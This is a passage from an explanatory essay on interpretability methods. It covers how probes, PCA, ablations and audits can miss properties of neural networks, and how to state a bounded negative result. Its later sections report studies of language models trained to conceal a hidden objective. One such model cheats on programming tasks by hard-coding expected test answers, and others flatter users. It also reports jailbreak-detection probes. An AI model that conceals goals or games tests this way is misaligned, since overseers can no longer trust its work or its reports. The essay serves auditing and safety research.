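The last column of the table shows an edit designed for onion representations. Csordás and colleagues learned a direction for each token and a scale for each position. To replace a token, they added the difference between the new token's direction and the old token's, multiplied by the scale for that position. When they fixed two of the scaling parameters instead of learning them, accuracy in the 64-unit network fell from 87% to 21%.

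*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) reasonably argues that, in general, a signal is less likely to be present if a nonlinear probe fails than if only a linear one does. The onion networks are an exception. On the 64-unit network, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences and a nonlinear one 4%, while a probe that peeled off one token at a time recovered 97%.

Csordás and colleagues also checked that their linear methods could work on networks this small. They trained 64-unit networks that did not receive their own output and so could not peel. On these, the linear probe recovered 89% of sequences, and swapping pairs succeeded 95% of the time. At 48 units, swapping succeeded only 18% of the time even in this kind of network, so the failure of linear swaps at that size is weaker evidence.

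The linear tests correctly found that the 64-unit network has no separate subspace for each position. It would be a mistake to conclude from them that the network doesn't store the tokens, because its 97% accuracy shows that it does. When a network performs a task that requires some information and a probe can't find that information, the next step is to try other forms of readout. But a more flexible readout also fits more networks, and an unrestricted map fits almost any network. The onion edit also worked 94% of the time on the largest network, which does have a separate subspace for each token, so its success doesn't show how a network stores the tokens.

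### A small signal that matters

Many analyses begin by keeping only the principal components with the most variance. Suppose a layer responds to cats and dogs, and its activity has a total variance of 1,000. Nine directions have a variance of 111 each and track things like light and background. A tenth has the value +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, so its variance is 1 if the animals are equally common. Keeping only the first nine would preserve 99.9% of the variance but discard the direction that identifies the animal perfectly.

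A researcher who keeps enough components to explain 99% of the variance will keep the nine and discard the tenth. If the nine are unrelated to the animal, a probe trained on them will do no better than chance at identifying it. The participation ratio also barely changes, from 9.02 with the tenth direction to 9.00 without it.

The next layer can still rely on the small signal. If one of its units gives the tenth direction a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1, the tenth contributes 100² × 1 = 10,000 to that unit's variance and the other nine contribute 999 in total. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) summarises the point as a formula:

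importance = variance × sensitivity.

In the example, sensitivity is the square of the weight. PCA measures only the variance.

The same work reports that two of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream held 90% of the variance after an early layer, but reducing the activity to those two dimensions ruined the model's predictions. In a Mistral model, the 128 directions with the most variance overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that best predicted a later layer's output. Two random sets of 128 directions among 4,096 would overlap by about 3%, so variance was almost useless for finding the directions that best predicted the later layer's output.

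Keeping only the top principal components can discard so much information about a property that the analysis appears to find nothing. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) compared ways of classifying activity from Qwen-3-8B, using a score on which guessing gets 0.5. Comparing each input with its nearest neighbours in the top ten principal components scored 0.519. The same comparison in ten directions chosen using the labels scored 0.661, and a linear probe on the whole layer scored 0.733.

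A researcher can detect this kind of false negative by probing the whole layer, or by ablating the discarded directions and checking whether the output changes. But a probe that uses every direction can much more easily fit the labels by chance. In a layer with 4,096 units, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of 100 inputs perfectly, so only its score on new inputs is evidence that the layer encodes the property.

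### The wrong inputs, layer or position

An analysis can miss a property that appears only in certain conditions. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied whether language models represent a word well before they write it. They trained linear probes on ordinary text to predict the token eight places ahead. In every layer of three models, the probes did about as well as a baseline that used only token frequency.

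Ordinary text was meant as a negative control, but a researcher who tested only ordinary text might have concluded that these models never represent words that far ahead. Ma and Rui then tested rhyming couplets. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," the model should end the next line with a rhyme such as "night". The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than the probes on ordinary text predicted their target tokens.

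These probes may have detected only the word "fright", which the model could have copied to the line break without using it there. Ma and Rui therefore replaced the activity at one position and layer with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line took the new rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activity at the last word of the first line often changed the rhyme in early layers, but did so much less often from about layer 30. Replacing it at the line break had its largest effect in layer 33, where 63% of the new lines changed rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%, from only five pairs of prompts). A test of the line break in early layers, or of the last word in late ones, would have found little effect.

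The right position to test also depends on the model. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the activity at the line break had almost no effect in any layer, but replacing it at the last word did have an effect. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 models towards a different rhyme, choosing the layer and position with the largest effect for each model. Steering at the last word consistently changed the rhyme, so testing only the line break would have missed the effect in many of these models.

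Even at the line break, the right place to look in Gemma, replacing the output of any single attention head had no measurable effect. Replacing three heads together had almost none, but replacing five changed the rhyme 46% of the time. Ma and Rui picked these heads by how strongly they attended to the last word of the first line, so they did not have to try thousands of combinations to find one that worked.

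Searching over many layers and positions makes a high score by chance likely. Suppose a researcher tests a useless probe at 40 layers and five positions, with 100 inputs per test. Each score will typically be within about 5 points of 50%. If the 200 scores are independent, the best will be about 64% on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activity, so the best score would be lower in practice, but still above 50%. *Legible Failures* (2026) avoids this problem by training probes on one set of inputs, choosing the layer on another and reporting the score on a third.

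Splitting the data incorrectly can also hide a real effect. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a data set of nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. If a pair is divided between the training and test sets, the probe tends to give the test example its twin's label, which is wrong. Accuracy in one layer was 24% with a random split and 56% when each pair stayed together, while the best layer reached about 88%. A researcher who chose a layer using the random split could easily have chosen a bad one.

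### Other parts of the network make up for the loss

Ablation can produce false negatives too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. One might expect the total effect to be larger, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones.

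Replacing a layer's output can understate what the layer contributes, because later layers can compensate. McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts about facts and replaced the output of an attention layer with its output for other prompts. The predicted token's logit often fell by less than the layer had directly added to it. A later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and some MLP layers that normally lower the logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss, so a layer that added 1 to the logit would seem to add only 0.3.

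*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted better without the head.

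Part of this compensation comes from rescaling. Before producing its logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything that remains gets scaled up. If the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the rest is scaled up by 2%, the remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. They suggest either holding the scaling fixed during an ablation or not setting heads to zero, because zeroing changes the stream's size most.

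Later components may also have been opposing the ablated one all along. If one component adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the first removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by varying the strength of an important signal in steps instead of deleting it. In four language models that judged statements true or false, 52 of the 81 later directions they tested opposed the signal roughly in proportion to its strength, so this opposition did not need an ablation to trigger it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers partly reverse the output of the layer just before them in five of seven model families, even without ablation. A small total effect can therefore accurately measure a component's net contribution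 even when its direct contribution is large.

A researcher can check for compensation by ablating a component together with its possible backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, did this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the earlier ones about Mary and John. Three attention heads supply the correct name, but ablating all three lowered the model's preference for it, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them along with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' separate effects would suggest.

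Gong and colleagues also searched for the backups without using the known list. They ranked heads by how much more ablating each one mattered once the three main heads were gone. This method ranked a backup above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

Such searches can turn up false backups. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and some pairs will seem to interact by chance. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The method then ranked a backup above another head only about 40% of the time, no better than guessing. Its success therefore depended on removing the right heads. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) likewise found in an image model that compensation depended on what the removed block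 had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

Ablating a group is also useful when each member contributes only part of an effect. In a version of Qwen that processes images, *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) identified 21 heads that favour the model's prior knowledge over what the image shows. Of the predictions that changed when all 21 heads were ablated together, 85.5% did not change when any one head was ablated alone.

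A search for backup circuits can itself give a false negative. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to tell living things from objects, then repeated the search that had found them. The second search found almost nothing, which suggests there was no compact backup. But because it used the same method and data, it could have missed a backup that was spread over many more connections or detectable only with other sentences.

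## When is a null result evidence that the property is absent?

An analysis can miss a property because the researcher used the wrong labels, looked in the wrong layer or discarded the relevant direction, so finding nothing is weak evidence by itself that the property is absent. How weak depends on whether the researcher failed to detect an effect, found one no larger than the control's, or showed that any effect is smaller than a stated size. People call all three null results, but only the third rules out a larger effect.

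### A probe that scores 52%

Suppose a linear probe trained to separate true statements from false ones classifies 52% of 200 new statements correctly, and half of those statements are true. The standard error of this score is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about 45% to 59%. The score doesn't differ significantly from 50% (p = 0.57), but the data are also compatible with a probe that is right 58% of the time.

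If the probe scores 52% on 5,000 statements instead, the interval is 50.6% to 53.4%. The score now differs significantly from chance (p = 0.005), but it is much stronger evidence that the probe can read almost nothing, because the interval excludes accuracies of 54% or more.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. If the probe's true accuracy were 55%, a test on 200 statements would detect the difference from chance only a little more than a quarter of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the usual target, the test would need about 780 statements. With 200 statements, the smallest accuracy the test can detect with 80% power is about 60%, and with 5,000 it is about 52%.

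Low power can also make a property seem to belong only to a population. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) tests whether a group of units carries information about a difference between classes beyond the rest of the layer, then tests smaller groups within it. Sometimes the large group passes the test but none of the smaller ones do. This may be because the information exists only in the joint activity, or because the tests on the smaller groups lack power. Redundancy can produce the same pattern. If two units are copies of each other, neither adds information beyond the rest of the layer, even though both carry it.

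*VERITAS* (2026), a system that tests hypotheses about medical images, sorts its non-significant results by statistical power. It labels a hypothesis "refuted" if the study had at least 80% power to detect the smallest effect of interest, and "underpowered" otherwise. A study of 13 patients with a power of 0.38 would be underpowered. This is better than treating every non-significant result as a refutation, but it can still label a hypothesis "refuted" when the data are compatible with the smallest effect of interest. Suppose the smallest accuracy of interest is 52%, and a probe scores 51.3% on 5,000 statements. The result isn't significant (p = 0.07) and the power is about 80%, so the label would be "refuted", even though the 95% confidence interval (49.9% to 52.7%) includes 52%.

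An equivalence test avoids this mistake. The researcher first chooses a range of accuracies too close to chance to matter, such as 46% to 54%, then tests whether the data rule out an accuracy of 54% or more and whether they rule out 46% or less. If the data rule out both, the researcher concludes that the accuracy lies within the range. For a score of 52%, the p value for the upper limit is 0.002 with 5,000 statements but 0.29 with 200, so only the larger sample supports that conclusion.

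A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the score can make almost any result pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, therefore gives the tightest margin that the data support. For a probe, this is

smallest margin = distance from chance + 1.645 × standard error,

which is 3.2 points with 5,000 statements and 7.8 points with 200. The study had more than 11,000 paired trials, so even a trivial effect would have differed significantly from chance. It also computed its standard errors by resampling whole pairs of items, since related items don't count as independent evidence. In the same way, 5,000 statements taken from 20 documents could be worth far fewer than 5,000.

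A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Here one hypothesis is that the accuracy is exactly 50%. For the other, we have to specify which accuracies to expect, and the Bayes factor depends heavily on that choice.

| Alternative to chance | 52% on 200 statements | 52% on 5,000 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Any accuracy from 50% to 60%, equally likely | 1.4 to 1 for chance | 10 to 1 against chance |
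| Any accuracy from 50% to 100%, equally likely | 7 to 1 for chance | 2 to 1 against chance |

The 7 to 1 ratio in favor of absence comes mostly from ruling out high accuracies, such as 80%, which are likely under the broad alternative. If the alternative instead makes modest accuracies likely, the same 200 statements provide almost no evidence about whether the property is absent.

All these calculations bound the accuracy of the trained probe, which may be much lower than that of the best possible probe. Suppose the layer has 4,096 independent units with equal variance, and true and false statements differ by 0.6 standard deviations along one direction. The best linear probe would score 62%. A probe that uses the difference between the class averages, trained on 1,000 statements, would score about 52%, because its estimate of the direction would be mostly noise. Testing it on more statements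 would only measure that accuracy more precisely. Training it on 50,000 statements would raise its accuracy to about 59%.

### When the result matches the control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on the language model BERT with probes on 100 copies with random weights. Probes for whether a film review is positive or negative did much better than guessing in every layer, but they did not differ significantly in any layer from the probes on the random copies. Probes for part of speech did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

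The other layers can still contain information about part of speech, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and random layers pass it on. Matching the control is evidence about what training added, not about whether the information is present. Similarly, researchers could decode a stimulus from monkeys' prefrontal cortex, but no better than from surrogate data.

Even the claim that training added nothing needs more than a non-significant difference. The probes for film reviews pulled further ahead of the random copies in later layers, so training may have had an effect that the test could not confirm. An equivalence test on the difference would put a limit on it. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) does this for the reconstruction losses of three methods, with 100 samples each. It could detect a shift of 0.00127 with 80% power,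 and the 90% interval for every pair of methods lay within 0.001 of zero. (The interval is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error.)

The number of controls also limits what a test can find. When each control is a separately randomised network,

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the real network) / (1 + number of controls).

The p value formula adds 1 because, if the null hypothesis is true, the real network is just another draw and is equally likely to have any rank. With 19 controls, a network that beats all of them has a p value of 1/20, or exactly 0.05. This is the lowest possible p value, so a researcher who requires p < 0.05 would get a null result from any network. With 20 controls, the lowest possible p value is 0.048. A researcher who tests 12 layers and divides the threshold by 12 needs at least 240 controls for any layer to pass.

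### Looking for something that researchers planted

A positive control is a case known to have the property. For a probe, the researcher can add a signal of known strength to the layer's activity and check whether the probe detects it. A probe trained on too few statements would fail this check.

To test methods that search for circuits, researchers need a whole network whose mechanism they know. *Tracr* (2023) compiles human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. The resulting networks are unusual because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues therefore trained 86 small transformers to implement known circuits. During training, they swapped activity between inputs in both the known algorithm and the network, and penalised the network when the two outputs differed. They also penalised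 any change in the output when they swapped the activity of a component outside the circuit, so that the network could not rely on such components.

Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which intervenes on the connections between components, did significantly better than subnetwork probing. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues concluded that it was "as good as ACDC" on these tasks. But a non-significant difference across 16 networks doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

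Other researchers plant a trait in a language model and ask investigators to find it. In the best-known example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%. The teams also had more than one tool, and Sam Marks later noted that searching text by meaning was a good baseline for this task, so we can't credit all of the success to analysing activity.

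Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

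Some of these failures came from the investigator. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. For a model that opposed AI regulation, by contrast, access to the SAE raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. A null result from an audit is therefore evidence about the tool and its user together.

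Scoring methods need positive controls too. For his audit of SAE benchmarks, Chanin built a "perfect oracle" SAE from the true features of synthetic data, as well as damaged SAEs with random or shuffled weights. If a benchmark can't separate the oracle from the damaged versions, a low score for a real SAE isn't evidence that the SAE missed anything.

### Do planted properties resemble learned ones?

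A null result is stronger evidence of absence when the method succeeds more often on positive controls, but that success rate depends on how researchers planted the property in the controls. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic is military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They tested these models with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activation vectors.

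The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly on it, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's outputs. The rate was 5.6% when that other model had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so the gaps between methods are unlikely to be training noise.

Suppose a trait is as likely to be present as absent, and a tool has no false positives. If the tool finds 41% of the traits that are present, a null result lowers the probability that the trait is present only from 50% to 37% (0.59/1.59). The probability falls to 46% if the tool finds 16% of them, and to 5% if it finds 95%. Most SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on realistic synthetic data recovered only 7–9% of the planted features. At that rate, finding no matching latent would lower the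 probability that a feature is present only from 50% to about 48%.

Planting a property in a model can make it unrealistically easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a trait that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Szablewski and colleagues tried to imitate ordinary training by building the quirk into data from one of the model's original training stages. The oracle's success rate on these models was only 10.8%.

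Planting a property can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about when to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation and made their reasoning easy to distinguish from the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens, which converts a layer's activity directly into word predictions, tended to improve at revealing the rule. This is a correlation, so the damage may not have been what hid the rule.

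Gupta and colleagues call *InterpBench* a worst-case test, arguing that a method that can't find circuits in such small networks won't find them in large ones. But they found that their training left the networks with very small gradients, which could explain why two gradient-based methods did badly. Those methods might do better on a naturally trained network. No single way of planting a property gives a trustworthy success rate, so a claim that a property is absent is stronger if the method has found properties planted in several ways.

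### Sparse autoencoders and harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a null result that led their team to give SAE research lower priority. They investigated whether SAEs could help detect prompts in which a user intends harm. They trained probes on layer 20 activations of Gemma 2 9B from 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (text meant to make a model comply). They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other data sets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

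A linear probe on the whole layer generalised better than probes limited to a few SAE latents. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a probe with only a few latents has fewer opportunities to use accidental clues in the training data. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

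The SAEs had also lost some of the information. A linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the layer scored within 0.003 of a probe on the layer's original activity for familiar prompts, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower for new kinds of prompts.

The ordinary linear probe is a positive control because it used the same activity and prompts. Its success rules out the wrong layer or unreadable labels as explanations, so this is good evidence that these SAEs are a poor basis for this detector. With 3,850 prompts, sampling error is probably below 0.01. How far the result generalises is less certain, because the new prompts used only two new jailbreaks and two new harmless disguises. The linear probe also benefited from the SAEs, because one SAE latent revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and the researchers cleaned the data before training the final probes.

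The result leaves open whether Gemma has a variable for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of several explanations. The model may not treat harmful intent as one concept, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no latent for it, and the linear probe would be combining many other concepts. Or the model may have the concept while the SAE lacks it or has a distorted version. Latents for accidental clues may also have predicted the training labels as well as the relevant latents did. The experiment only read the activity, so it doesn't show whether later layers use the linear probe's direction.

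In the discussion of the report, Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not have won. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. Neel Nanda, one of the report's authors, replied that a slightly worse score would not have worried him, but that a clear gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. He added that this was only one of several failures that led the team to change its priorities. His reply is a reasonable defence of that decision, but he concedes that harmful intent may not be a "true concept" in the model. The gap alone therefore can't show that the SAEs missed a concept the model has.

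### When the measure is only a stand-in

Another commenter suggested that the SAE might have learned the model's own version of harmful intent, which differs slightly from the benchmark's. A linear probe trained on the benchmark's labels would follow the benchmark's definition and score higher, even if the SAE latent described the model better. The commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. But refusal is also only a proxy for harmful intent, since Smith and colleagues deliberately counted a prompt as harmful even when a jailbreak succeeded and the model complied.

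Planning, abstraction and having a "world model" raise the same difficulty, because researchers have no agreed measure of them and must test a stand-in. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim as one of four basic ways an analysis can fail. Its example is a false positive, in which a researcher treats a successful linear probe as evidence that the network computes a concept. The mismatch can also produce a false negative. Linear probes for black and white discs failed on Othello-GPT, but this ruled out only a linear code for colour. The network turned out to represent the discs as "mine" and "yours".

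People who believe that a network has the property can therefore answer any null result by saying that the stand-in was wrong. Sometimes they are right, as with Othello. But if they can always give this answer, no experiment can count against their claim. Their critics can make the opposite mistake by testing a weak stand-in and concluding that the property is absent. In a related complaint, one reviewer of the study of spatial units in image networks said it had used looser criteria for its units than neuroscientists use for real cells.

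The two sides can make progress by agreeing before the experiment on which measurements would count as evidence. These measurements should have different weaknesses. For example, a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use, while an ablation can show no effect because other components compensate. If all the measurements give estimates tightly bounded around zero, anyone who still believes in the property should have to name another measurement that would come out differently.

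For some purposes the dispute doesn't matter. Someone who wants to block dangerous requests needs a detector that follows people's definition of harm, whatever concepts the model uses. A detector that doesn't match that definition has failed as a tool, but its failure isn't evidence about what the network represents.

### How to state a negative result

A sound negative claim names the property, the readout, the inputs, the layers and the smallest effect that the test could have detected. For the probe that scored 52%, a full version might look like this:

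| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | Whether a statement is true, according to the data set's labels |
| Readout | A linear probe trained on 50,000 statements |
| Inputs | 5,000 new statements, half of them true |
| Layers | Layer 12, at the last token |
| Smallest detectable effect | An accuracy of 52%, with 80% power |
| Limit on the effect | An accuracy below 53.2%, with 95% confidence |
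| Positive control | The same probe found an added signal of known strength |

These results support the claim that this probe recovers almost no information about truth from layer 12 on statements like these. They are not enough to conclude that the model does not represent truth, because it could do so nonlinearly, in other layers or for other kinds of statement.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls a result of this kind a "bounded absence". In one case, it concludes that any selectivity is smaller than 0.4 standard deviations for the instrument and sample size used. In another experiment, the interval was too wide to fit inside the chosen margin, so the paper claims neither an effect nor an absence.

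To extend the claim to the whole network, a researcher has to test every layer and report the highest of the upper limits. This negative claim needs no correction for the number of layers, unlike a search for a layer where the probe works. The reported limit can be too low only if the upper limit for the layer with the highest true accuracy is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time.
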